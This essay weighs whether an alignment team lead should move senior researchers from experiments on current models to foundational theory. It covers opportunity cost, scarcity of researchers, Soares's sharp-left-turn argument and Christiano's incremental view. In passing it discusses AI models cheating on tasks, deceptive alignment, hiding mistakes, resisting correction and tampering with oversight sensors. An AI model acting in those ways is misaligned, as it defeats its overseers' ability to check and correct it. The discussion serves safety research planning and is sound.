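# Moving top alignment researchers to foundational analysis: the opportunity costs and how to weigh them

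## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

AI alignment research studies how to get AI systems, including systems more capable than people, to pursue what their developers or users intend. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models, such as training a model to be more honest or measuring how often it cheats on a task. Others work on the field's foundations, asking whether its problem is well posed, whether it can be solved, and what theory a solution would need. Few people can start a new line of either kind of research, and AI development continues while they work. If one of them spends a year on foundations, the field goes without the experiments they could have run in that time.

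Suppose a research lead has ten senior people, all running experiments on current models. Four train models to admit their own mistakes. Three build monitors, which are programs that read a model's output and flag misbehaviour. The other three design tests for deception, which they hope a developer will one day use to certify a model as safe. A funder now asks the lead to have some of the ten study whether this approach can work at all once models are far more capable than the people checking them.

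Serious people have that doubt. In *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. So the lead cannot dismiss the funder. But the request is vague. It could mean lending two people to the question for six weeks or moving three people to it for two years, which would take far more of the researchers' time.

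### Alignment, direct work and foundations

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the common definition of alignment as AI systems behaving in accordance with human intentions or values. Intentions and values are different targets, since a model might follow its developer's instructions exactly without sharing anyone's values. Intentions are more useful to the lead, because a team can write them down and test a model against them.

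Großmann adds that somebody has to specify the intention in advance, since otherwise almost any bad outcome can be called "unintended" afterwards. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of that time, the system would have done what people wanted. But if Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a critic who judged only by consequences would have to call the same act misaligned.

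*Direct alignment work* is research meant to align AI systems or to measure whether they are aligned, mostly through experiments on existing models. A commenter under *Defining alignment research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also sorts research by the researcher's goals, which a lead can assign. All ten people in the example do direct work.

Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, another LessWrong post, used a narrower definition. They counted only work that tries to align superintelligent systems, and concluded that almost nobody does it. They classed evaluations of what models can do, risk assessment and policy as indirect. One commenter objected that many techniques and lessons from today's models would probably stay important for stronger ones, and put the number of people on direct alignment work at a few hundred. The wider definition suits the lead better. Under the narrow one, the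 ten were never working on alignment, so moving them would by definition be no loss to alignment, when the size of that loss is something the lead has to estimate.

*Foundational analysis* is work on the concepts, assumptions and theory beneath alignment research. For example, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) analyses 94 alignment papers to find out what theory of human values they assume. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the economics of principals and agents, where one party acts on behalf of another, to set out when an alignment problem arises. It proposes no new alignment method.

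Foundational analysis sometimes involves experiments. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can evaluate it. He calls it empirical when experiments can bear on the answer, and conceptual when people can only think and argue about it. Foundational questions can be of either kind, and some move from conceptual to empirical. Carlsmith's example is deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training only to get through it. For years researchers could only discuss this, until models became capable enough for them to begin testing parts of it.

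### Premise checks and theory-building

A *premise check* is a bounded inquiry into whether an assumption that a research programme depends on is true. Großmann questions one such assumption in his paper. The lead's three test designers hope to certify models as safe, but Großmann argues that a general procedure for certifying alignment is unlikely to exist. He cites proofs about deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on every possible input. For simple feed-forward networks, this task is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the network grows. For architectures with the full power of a general-purpose computer, it is undecidable, which means that no procedure can return the right answer every time.

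These are worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges, and particular systems or properties may still be easy to verify. To tell the lead whether the results undermine the three designers' work, two people read the proofs and the project plan and write out exactly what guarantee the tests have to deliver. If the plan is to promise good behaviour on every input, the proofs rule it out, and the designers need a new goal. If the plan is to estimate how often a model fails on the kinds of task its users set, the proofs do not rule that out, so the designers can carry on and the two return to their experiments.

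*Theory-building* is open-ended work towards a general theory, for example of agents, learning or oversight. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes the procedure he hopes ARC's theory-building will lead to. Researchers would watch a model during training, detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to improve an estimator, a mathematical tool that predicts a model's behaviour from its inner workings rather than from trial runs. Given a description of the inputs the model will receive, the estimator would yield a probability of catastrophic failure, and developers would then train the model to reduce that probability.

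If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion runs, testers who run it a million times have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A good enough estimator could reveal the danger even if none of those runs went wrong.

Nobody can say when such a programme will end, because each advance in a healthy theory creates more work. Winer writes that over about 15 months, new ideas at ARC produced many concrete technical problems, and that progress on these problems clarified the overall picture, which led to further technical progress.

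Assigning two people for six weeks takes 12 person-weeks, a little over 2 per cent of the ten-person team's year. Assigning three people for two years takes 312 person-weeks, 26 times as much. The lead can hold the first figure to 12 by setting an end date and keeping to it, but the 312 is a guess because it depends on when a theory will be ready. A colleague can keep someone's experiment running for six weeks, but over two years the experiment either passes to a new owner or ends.

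A premise check is an inquiry with a clear boundary. An example is "Does our training method assume that everyone who rates the model's answers wants the same thing?" Two people can settle that question and write up the answer. "Is alignment well defined?" is much broader, and as open as any question in philosophy. A lead who approves the narrow question and lets it drift into the broad one has started theory-building without deciding to.

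### What a move really costs

The ten researchers earn the same salaries wherever they work, so payroll doesn't measure the cost of moving them. The relevant figure is the *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative given up when someone uses a resource for something else. If a woman spends a free Saturday painting her fence instead of taking a paid shift worth £120, the fence costs her £120 in forgone pay, plus the price of the paint.

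*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists opportunity cost among the risks of its own field, mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks. Heavy investment in the field could delay safeguards that act on a model's behaviour. The paper recommends estimating, before any large investment, how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same resource. The lead needs to make the same comparison before moving researchers.

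Making the choice properly takes two more ideas. The first is the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened otherwise. Driving a neighbour to the station is a real favour if they would have missed the train, but a very small one if a bus was about to leave. The lead has to ask whether another team would have built the monitors anyway, and whether ARC or a university researcher would have done the foundational work without these three.

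*Replaceability* is the share of a departing researcher's work that others would do anyway. Suppose a baker who makes 100 loaves a day falls ill, and her colleagues bake 80 of them for her. Her work is then 80 per cent replaceable, and the bakery loses 20 loaves. It also loses whatever the colleagues would otherwise have made in that time, such as a tray of cakes, and people tend to overlook this second loss. Similarly, if the lead moves a researcher who builds monitors and a test designer takes over, the monitors still get built, but the work on tests suffers.

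### Who counts as a top researcher

Here, a *top researcher* is one of the few people who can start and lead a promising research direction, rather than extend an existing one. Seniority is not enough, since all ten people in the example are senior but perhaps two could start an agenda that the others would want to join. Much of this skill is called research taste. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, defines research taste as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects well and set priorities without constant guidance.

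*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, an earlier MATS report by yams, Jones and colleagues (2024), sorts people into types. Connectors link theory to experiment and think up new directions. Iterators run quick experiments and learn from each. Amplifiers manage projects and people. A top researcher need not be a Connector. The report classes Chris Olah as an Iterator, even though his work on the "Circuits" programme would ordinarily count as originating and leading a research direction. Barez and colleagues credit Olah and co-workers with that programme, part of the early work on which modern mechanistic interpretability rests.

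People also disagree about how to recognise a top researcher before their results are known. According to yams and colleagues, Connectors are extremely difficult to identify in advance. The method their interviewees most widely trusted was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks. A few thought a measure of general intelligence or a programming test would be enough. One complained that there are many "idea guys" whose ideas are not very good.

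Experts' judgments are not neutral either. Carlsmith points out that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is any good, so who counts as "top" depends on whom you ask. Someone who thinks theory is hopeless will not rank even a brilliant theorist as the leader of a promising direction. The lead faces a similar problem, because the team's two strongest people earned that reputation by leading experiments, and nobody knows yet whether they would be any good at foundational analysis.

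### Why the choice is hard, and an order for making it

A move disrupts current work immediately, and the lead can list the effects, such as a monitor that ships late or a test that has no owner. The benefits are less certain because they depend on four conditions: a useful theory has to exist, these particular researchers have to find it, they have to find it before developers build the systems that need it, and the developers have to use it. If each condition had even odds, independently of the others, all four would hold about one time in sixteen. A lead who counts only certain effects will never move anyone, but a one-in-sixteen chance may justify a move when success would mean control over systems more capable than people. That chance is still hard to defend to a funder at the end of the first year.

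The choice is harder because the two kinds of work differ in feedback. The people who stay on experiments produce results every few weeks. In purely conceptual work, on Carlsmith's account, people think, argue and come to a view, but have no experiment to check whether they were right. A lead who hears nothing from three theorists for six months cannot easily tell deep work from a dead end. According to another comment under *PSA*, incremental work also looks more exciting as AI improves, because the problems of real systems come closer to the long-run problems that worried researchers. A lead who delays releasing people from experiments may therefore find it harder to do so each year.

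The lead can make the choice manageable by first considering the expected yield, which means asking how foundational work could change what the team does and whether foundations have to come before methods, as some researchers insist. If no possible answer would change anything, the discussion can stop there. Otherwise, the lead needs to estimate the cost of moving people, which depends on who they are, who would cover for them and how well they would do in an unfamiliar subject. The lead then needs to consider the cost of delay, because a theory that arrives too late is worth little and adding staff doesn't always speed it up.

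The lead can use these estimates to decide which premises deserve a quick check before anyone changes jobs. The next step is to consider substitutes. Other people or AI systems might do part of the foundational work, and the team might find ways to influence how models behave without a full theory. The lead can then set the split by comparing what one more person would add on each side. Before the first person moves, the lead should write down how the new programme will run and what result, or how long without results, would send its members back to their experiments.

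## What foundational work is expected to deliver

Foundational work is worth most if today's alignment methods stop working once models become far more capable than the people checking them. If the methods keep working, a theory would still help, but the field could manage without one. To estimate the yield of foundational work, the lead therefore starts by looking at the work the ten people already do and asking whether what they learn from today's models will apply to much more capable ones.

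### The case for foundations first

The ten researchers work largely by trial and error. They train a model, watch it misbehave, change something and try again. This works only if the mistakes show up and someone can still correct them. A model more capable than its overseers might hide its mistakes or resist correction, and then the developers could not try again.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a detailed version of this argument in a 2022 essay. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities start to generalise to many new domains but its alignment doesn't. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, and their instincts once served that end well enough. Then human abilities grew rapidly, mostly through culture rather than genes, and people invented birth control, which let them follow those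 instincts without reproducing.

Soares reviewed about a dozen research plans to see whether each one dealt with this problem. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares agreed that truthfulness would be good to have, but he saw no reason why it should survive the turn any better than other trained traits. The same objection applies to the work of the four people on the lead's team who train models to admit their mistakes.

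Another plan, eliciting latent knowledge, is to train a second system to report what the first one knows, including whether it is contemplating deception. Developers would then train the bad behaviour away. Soares objected that the AI's newest abilities might not have come from training, in which case more training might not fix the problems they cause, or not quickly. He also objected that the AI's concepts might change so much that the second system could no longer read them. He compared this to scanning mammals' brains throughout evolution and decoding vision quite well, until one species invents language and starts thinking about topology. If the second system became capable enough to keep up, developers would have to keep it honest too, which is the same problem they had with the first.

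Soares thought better of a few lines of work. He endorsed interpretability, though he doubted that it would solve the hard problem by itself. He also praised the "natural abstractions" agenda of John Wentworth, who suspects that facts about the world determine which concepts are useful, so that people could learn to recognise an alien mind's concepts. Soares thought this agenda was aimed at the real problem but didn't expect it to succeed. He guessed that theoretical work on the nature of minds would take about another century at the previous decade's rate of progress. He forecast "death by problem not assailed" and wanted far more attempts, ideally a hundred largely unrelated agendas.

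That is a good argument for a bigger and more varied field, but it gives the lead much less reason to move three particular people. Three people add little to a project that might take a century, unless they make a breakthrough that shortens it. Soares allows for that possibility, suggesting that one person among fifty might solve the whole problem where a group of only a handful would not.

The essay also assumes that the sharp left turn described in an earlier post will happen. Soares wrote most of his opponents' lines himself, in imagined dialogues, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. One imagined opponent makes a good point: natural selection wasn't an attempt to make people care about reproduction as such, whereas developers do try to align their models, and a little cleverness in training may be enough. Soares replied that the clever ideas he had considered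 would fail, and he asked for specific ones. Asking for specifics is fair, but it doesn't show that the turn will happen.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a later and starker piece from MIRI, argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. But it proposes an aggressive policy response as the remedy. A lead who accepts its diagnosis could reasonably conclude that neither theory nor experiments will be ready in time, and that the three people should work on slowing AI development instead. Other critics doubt that alignment can be solved at all, and the lead can check that premise separately.

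### Why researchers drift towards tractable problems

It is odd that so few people work on the hard parts if they matter so much. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) offers an explanation that doesn't assume anyone is lazy or dishonest. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, with similar training.

Alice chooses to work on eliciting latent knowledge. After a few months she understands much better why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob chooses debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer. After a few months he has some toy results. He feels that he is making progress, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he has produced something, even though it is hard to measure how much he has done for humanity's survival.

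The effect is large across a whole field. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. Each year, 80 per cent of the people on hard problems give up or lose their funding, compared with 10 per cent of the people on easy ones. After two years, 2 people are left on hard problems and about 40 on easy ones, so roughly 5 per cent of the remaining researchers work on hard problems, even though nobody decided that those problems were less important.

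Wentworth acknowledges that the arithmetic would be the same if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. He assumes that most of the field chooses problems because they are easy rather than because they are the right ones, and links to other posts for the argument. His model therefore can't show that experiments are a waste of time, but it does undermine the common defence that most alignment researchers run experiments and the majority can't be wrong. The lead's ten people are all experimentalists, which may reflect who gets funded more than what works.

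Wentworth adds a second mechanism that operates before any funder is involved. Carol, another invented newcomer, notices that a capable AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and turns back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier version is useful marginal progress or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one.

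This part of the argument is difficult to test, because someone with good reasons for choosing a tractable problem will say much the same things as someone avoiding a harder one because it is daunting. As a remedy, Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who in his experience see ways to make progress where others see none, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. If he is right about the skill required, few of the lead's ten researchers may qualify. If he is also right about selection, anyone who does move will need funding that continues through a year or more without results. Such funding would also support people who are making no progress and haven't noticed.

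### The case for incremental work

Christiano counted a few hundred people on direct alignment work in a June 2026 reply to Nguyen and Barnett's post. By then, Nguyen and Barnett had added an edit calling their original title unnecessarily provocative. They wrote that much of the safety community's other work, perhaps all of it, is ultimately meant to bring about aligned superintelligence less directly, and that they had no firm view on where to draw the line. They still made the milder claim that not much work unarguably counts as direct. They took no position on whether this was a mistake, and mentioned that neither of them worked on alignment.

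Christiano's reply under *PSA* is the best short defence of incremental work. He expects several kinds of work to stay useful for stronger systems, including supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check, learning how trained behaviour such as honesty generalises, and attacking models to find their weaknesses. He said that if asked for the best way to work on alignment, he might suggest building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. He finds it very plausible that better scientific understanding and measurement are most of what matters.

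The plan behind much of this work is to align systems slightly more capable than people and then continue from there, which Christiano describes as building the plane while flying it. Each generation of models only has to be safe enough to help with the next. Another commenter distinguished the goal of finding a method that works at any level of capability from the goal of finding one that works for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then work out how to align their successors. The second goal may be much easier, and it is plausibly sufficient if those systems have enough time. Many disagreements about whether current methods "scale" arise because people have different goals in mind.

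Christiano also conceded a real chance that other methods will break down during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, or will never work particularly well. He thinks machine learning researchers, policy makers and the effective altruism community predictably underrate foundational work. A lead might discount these views because Christiano runs ARC and would be defending his own institution. His defence of incremental work should be discounted less, because he was correcting a post that named ARC first among the few groups doing real alignment work.

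Christiano defends incremental work even though he thinks the danger is serious. In November 2026, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised his position as a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. According to Patel, Christiano hopes that AI systems will solve the remaining problem themselves during the intelligence explosion. Incremental work therefore has to keep models trustworthy long enough for them to do that.

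There is some evidence that the incremental approach has worked so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned, despite some problems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes one possible reason. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and seem to pick up an understanding of human values from it, so developers have less to instil by trial and error. The article also notes that progress towards more powerful models has been more incremental than some people feared. This supports the incremental approach, because smaller steps between models give developers more chances to spot a failure while they can still fix it.

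Hubinger is still very worried about future models, and Soares would say he is right to be. In 2022 Soares was already complaining about people who planned to change their minds when models turned out to be bad at ethical questions. He never predicted that models would be bad at them, and he thinks everyone should expect well-behaved models before the turn.

### What engineering history shows

A commenter on *PSA* then claimed that since at least the 18th century, people have built every new science and major branch of engineering by trial and error, guided by a narrow understanding, and that the deep theory usually came much later. If so, waiting for a theory of alignment would be strange. Other commenters gave examples for and against this claim, but most were arguing from memory, so the details may be unreliable.

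Steam engines came about 100 years before thermodynamics, and Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked. Both technologies were useful without a theory, but people could also recover from their failures. When a can spoiled, someone threw it away and tried a different method. Even a lethal failure was local. One commenter pointed out that an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people, and everyone else could learn from it. A theory would still have helped with canning. Someone who knows about germs thinks of boiling the can on the first try, whereas someone who knows only that exposed food goes bad may need many tries. Appert's approach is fine if alignment allows many tries, but working without a theory is worrying if it allows only one.

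The other side's favourite example is general relativity. Einstein proposed in 1907 that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and published his field equations in 1915. The theory accounted for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and physicists did not detect the gravitational waves it predicted until 2015. So a theory can be right about things nobody has yet observed, which is what alignment theorists hope for. But Einstein had no deadline, and a mistake would have hurt nobody. The commenter who made the original claim replied that historians of physics consider general relativity the exception, and that special relativity grew out of experimental puzzles and had many failed, largely forgotten predecessors. A lead who thinks only of Einstein will overestimate the chance that three people with a good idea will succeed.

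Stealth aircraft are a more practical counterexample. One commenter argued that shape reduces an aircraft's radar signature by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and materials by a factor of only about 10, and that engineers found the right shapes by calculation. For comparison, he said that the SR-71, a 108-foot spy plane from the 1960s, had the radar signature of a Piper Cub, a small light aircraft, after a lot of trial and error. He believed his figures came from a memoir about the planes' engineers, but he couldn't check the page. If they are roughly right, theory achieved reductions that trial and error could not, which shows that it can be far more efficient than experiment. But testing a stealth shape that fails is harmless, so the example doesn't show whether theory can replace experiments that are too dangerous to run.

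The atomic bomb is the closest parallel to the alignment problem, because physicists had to approach a threshold that could be disastrous to cross by accident. The key quantity was the reproduction factor, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. Starting from 100 fissions, a factor of 0.9 leads to about 35 in the tenth generation after them and the reaction dies out, while a factor of 1.1 leads to about 259 and the reaction keeps growing.

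Commenters disagreed about how much theory the physicists had. One said the experimental piles of 1939 to 1941 came before any developed theory of reactors. Another replied that physicists knew the threshold existed, knew what to measure and had invented control rods well before any pile reached it. The commenters agreed that nobody could calculate the factor from first principles, partly because it depended on tiny impurities, so the physicists had to measure it.

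Physicists used theory to work out where the danger began and which measurements below that point would be informative above it, and they used experiments to get the numbers. The useful question for the lead is whether today's models resemble a pile with a reproduction factor of 0.9. Christiano's side thinks they do, at least enough to make measurements on weak models worthwhile. Soares's side thinks nobody knows what quantity would play the role of the reproduction factor in alignment, so researchers may be measuring things that stop mattering at the threshold. If Soares is right, a modest theory that identified the correct quantity to measure would be very valuable, even if it fell far short of a full account of minds.

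One commenter accepted that theory without experiments has a poor record, but preferred it even though it probably won't work. He argued that testing alignment on a real superintelligence means building the thing that kills us. The obvious reply is that researchers can experiment on weaker systems, and that coordination can delay stronger ones only for so long. The commenter called the choice a judgment call, and the historical examples don't settle it because none involved a machine that might deceive the engineers testing it.

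### Evidence that would separate the two sides

People cite the good behaviour of current models in this dispute, but it hardly helps to settle it because both sides expected it. Suppose Soares would have given an 80 per cent chance of models behaving as well as today's, and someone on the incremental side would have given 90 per cent. A lead who started out undecided should multiply even odds by 90/80, which raises their confidence in the incremental view from 50 to about 53 per cent.

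The lead needs observations that the two sides would predict differently, and the team can produce some of these itself. The three people who build monitors could take one they tuned on last year's model and run it, unchanged, on this year's. They would plant known misbehaviour and count how much the monitor catches. If its success rate goes from 95 per cent to 93 and then 90 over successive generations, the decline is gradual and the team can plan repairs. If it drops from 95 to 40 in one generation, the lead should take abrupt failure much more seriously. A gradual decline would be weaker evidence than a sudden one, because Soares expects the break at a level of capability that nobody has reached.

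A second experiment would test the central premise of his argument, that an AI can gain abilities from sources other than training, as humans did from culture. The team could keep a model's weights fixed while it accumulated months of notes, tools and worked solutions, then measure whether it had become more capable and whether it still did what its users intended. If its abilities grew and its alignment deteriorated, the team would have a small version of the left turn to study. If its abilities grew and its alignment held across many such trials, the case for the turn would be weaker.

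Theorists can produce evidence too. On a small network, researchers can run enough trials to measure the true failure rate, then check whether an estimator of the kind ARC hopes to build predicted it correctly and with less computation than running the network. A record of correct predictions would give the lead evidence that this kind of theory can deliver something, but no evidence about whether the left turn is real.

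### From a dispute to a probability

The lead has to act before all this evidence comes in, and so needs a probability estimate. The first step is to write down a falsifiable claim, such as "current methods, improved at the usual rate, will fail to control the first systems clearly more capable than us." Without the words "the first systems", people would answer two different questions and their estimates couldn't be compared.

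Hubinger uses a graph by Chris Olah that shows the difficulty of alignment as a probability distribution, so a person can put some weight on easy, some on very hard and some on impossible. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a post from early 2026, tries to place alignment on Olah's scale. It first works out how much difficulty each label on the scale represents, then estimates how much work the field has done and how much progress that work has produced. The lead can do the same in an afternoon with a few people who disagree.

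The easiest mistake in estimating the chance of success is to misjudge how correlated the approaches are. Suppose there are three approaches, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 40 per cent chance of working, in line with Christiano's view that none has better than even odds. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. If they all depend on the same assumption about how models generalise, they fail together, and that chance rises to 60 per cent. Soares's argument is largely about correlation, since he expects one event to break most of the field's methods at once.

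Now suppose the lead takes 22 per cent as the incremental side's estimate of the probability of failure and 95 per cent as the estimate of someone who agrees with Soares. If the lead thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Soares is right, the overall probability of failure is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 22, or about 44 per cent. If the lead gives him a 10 per cent chance, the overall probability is 29 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is a little under 60. So raising the lead's confidence in Soares fivefold, from 10 to 50 per cent, only doubles the probability that the field will need something new.

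The earlier example, with even odds on each of four conditions, put the chance that a move delivers a theory developers use in time at one in sixteen. Multiplying this by the 44 per cent chance that the field needs the theory gives a chance of about 2.7 per cent that the field needs it and the move supplies it. If the chance that these particular people find the theory is one in twenty instead of one in two, the result falls to under 0.3 per cent. But the estimates are not independent, because a theory of alignment is probably harder to find if alignment is hard enough to defeat every current method. The lead should therefore estimate the odds of the four conditions on the assumption that alignment is that hard.

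Even if the incremental methods would have worked without a theory, a theory could still make them more reliable or reduce the resources they need. The lead can add this smaller benefit separately. The main estimate depends much more on who would do the work than on whether Soares or Christiano is right, and the lead knows far more about the ten people than about superintelligence.

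## How scarce top researchers are and what is lost when one changes direction

In 2026, a lead who moved three people off experiments would have found it difficult to hire replacements, even at an organisation with plenty of money. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests how capable and risky AI models are, had 35 staff in August and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Beth Barnes, who founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider that she would like a team many times larger, and that METR could raise the money but was held back by a lack of talent, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Business Insider's article. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally.

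Barnes's statement is more credible than the usual complaint about staffing, because the head of a charity gains little by telling donors that money isn't the problem. She also wants other resources. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes her as calling METR and the developers' own safety teams "woefully under-resourced". They struggle to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims and run all the tests that companies and governments request.

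METR's president, Chris Painter, said its salaries are close to what AI companies pay, but don't come with shares. He thought more company employees might join if governments set clear rules for the industry, which could ease the shortage.

The shortage could also get worse, because new employers may soon compete for the same people. Some legislators want independent organisations to audit AI developers, and a proposal in Massachusetts would give the auditors early access to models. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and that training more may take longer than many expect.

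All this evidence concerns people who can do skilled safety work. People who can start a new line of research are much rarer, and any count of them depends on the standard used. In 2023 Soares named five as examples: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, Christiano, Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy. One of his readers guessed that about 300 people worldwide were working on anything that sounded like AI safety. The resulting ratio of one in sixty is unreliable, because Soares wasn't trying to list everyone and the 300 was a guess. The lead's own estimate of two people in ten uses a lower standard and starts from a senior team, which might have nobody to move by Soares's standard.

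### Where replacements come from

When the lead does manage to hire someone, the field gains only if that person wasn't already doing equally useful work. A lead who recruits from another safety team leaves that team with a gap to fill. For example, when Benton announced a move to METR in September 2026 (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*), METR gained an experienced researcher from Anthropic's safety team. The move may still have been good, since Benton thinks competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety.

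Critics have raised this point about METR's hiring. Someone involved in recruitment there replied that only two or three employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another commenter recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around the AI safety scene for four to eight years. Both could be right, because many people spend years on short projects or looking for funding before they get a full-time job. Such people are the lead's best source of replacements. Hiring them takes little away from other teams, though they need time to learn the work.

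AI systems can also take over some of what a departing researcher did. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that developers have improved models most on work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Training models to choose new research directions is much harder, because nobody can quickly tell whether a choice was good. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports METR's latest tests of models on tasks that matter for AI research. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

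If a top researcher leaves the team that builds monitors, AI agents may be able to write most of the code for the next monitor, but they are less likely to notice that the team should be building something else. Agents have therefore made an ordinary experimenter easier to replace than a few years ago, but they have helped much less with replacing someone who sets directions. Because models are improving quickly, the lead should repeat the comparison before each move rather than rely on the previous year's results.

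### Whether top researchers speed each other up

Losing a top researcher would harm the field less if others could take over the work. Soares argued in 2023 that they mostly can't, because alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team with four times as many highly skilled researchers would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person with the vision to lead research starts a new line of research. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes don't help each other, and Wentworth's arrival did not speed up either.

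Soares illustrated the problem with a toy model he called crappy. Suppose every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of work. If one leader starts today, the field has a solution in 30 years. If nine more start today on other approaches, the field has ten solutions in 30 years, but the first comes no sooner. Soares thought that support staff and a few like-minded colleagues could roughly double one leader's speed, which would cut the wait to 15 years.

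Soares blamed the size of the subject. In his view, there are a great many possible approaches, few people have an intuition that points towards any of them, and two people who do are unlikely to have the same one. He had tried several ways to get leaders to work in one direction and failed, but he allowed that someone else might succeed.

If he is right, nobody takes over when one of the lead's two strongest people leaves an experimental agenda. The others may finish the experiments she had planned, but they won't think of the ones she would have planned next. Assigning her to an existing theory programme wouldn't help much either, because she would probably start her own.

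Several readers objected to the fixed 30 years because research takes an unpredictable amount of time and the field needs only one approach to succeed. One reader suggested an exponential distribution, in which a person's chance of success at any moment doesn't depend on how long they have already worked. If each of *n* independent researchers would take 30 years on average, the first success comes after 30/*n* years on average. Five people would therefore take six years on average, the same as if they had stacked.

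That is too optimistic, because an exponential distribution allows for alignment being solved almost immediately. Another reader pointed out that every approach may need some minimum time, however many people try. If the minimum is 10 years, followed by an unpredictable period that averages 20, the expected wait is 10 + 20/*n* years.

| Independent researchers | Soares's toy model | No minimum time | Minimum of 10 years |
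|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 5 | 30 years | 6 years | 14 years |
| 20 | 30 years | 1.5 years | 11 years |

In the last column, the first four extra people save 16 years and the next fifteen save only three. The minimum is serial time, which extra people can't shorten, and it matters a lot when there is a deadline.

A related reply is that more independent attempts raise the expected quality of the field's best result. This matters because the value of research probably has a heavy tail, with a few results worth vastly more than a typical one, so the field depends mostly on the best one. One reader who simulated this found that the expected value of the best result rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

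The simulation fits a standard model, the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a result is worth more than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^α. The expected best of *n* attempts then grows roughly as *n*^(1/α). If α is 1.1, which gives a very heavy tail, the expected best becomes about eight times as good with ten times as many attempts. If α is 2, it becomes about three times as good. The gain is small for a bell curve, which has no heavy tail. Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the expected best from about 1.5 standard deviations above average to about 2.5.

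The same model gives a rough estimate of what a field loses when one person leaves. With α at 1.1, a field with 20 independent directions loses about 4.5 per cent of its expected best result when one of them ends, while a field with only four gains about 22 per cent when it adds a fifth. So if experimenters are pursuing many different directions and theorists only a few, a top researcher who moves to theory may add more there than her old field loses. This assumes that the directions are independent, that results in the two fields are worth about the same, and that she is as good at theory as she was at experiments.

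Other readers thought that researchers' efforts fail to add up partly because of habit. In most academic fields, someone who reinvents a known idea has trouble publishing it, so people have to build on earlier work. On alignment forums, researchers can win more credit by formalising an idea in their own way. One reader thought alignment researchers would have understood agents and predictive systems several years sooner if they had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Another blamed management, arguing that coordinating talented people is a separate skill from research, and that a researcher's few failed attempts are little evidence of whether a good manager could do it.

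The historical evidence in that discussion was thin. One reader recalled that projects which concentrated brilliant people on one problem had been extremely successful. Another replied that people remember the successes, and listed failures such as Project Pluto, an American attempt to build a nuclear-powered missile, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. A third asked historians to list important discoveries and study how each came about, which would be much better evidence than these examples.

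The lead of a team of ten can test this for their own team, without settling it for the whole field, by assigning a second person to each important agenda several months before anyone moves. If the second person starts proposing good experiments of their own, the agenda can continue after its leader moves. If they only carry out what the leader suggests, Soares is right about that agenda at least.

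### The pivot penalty

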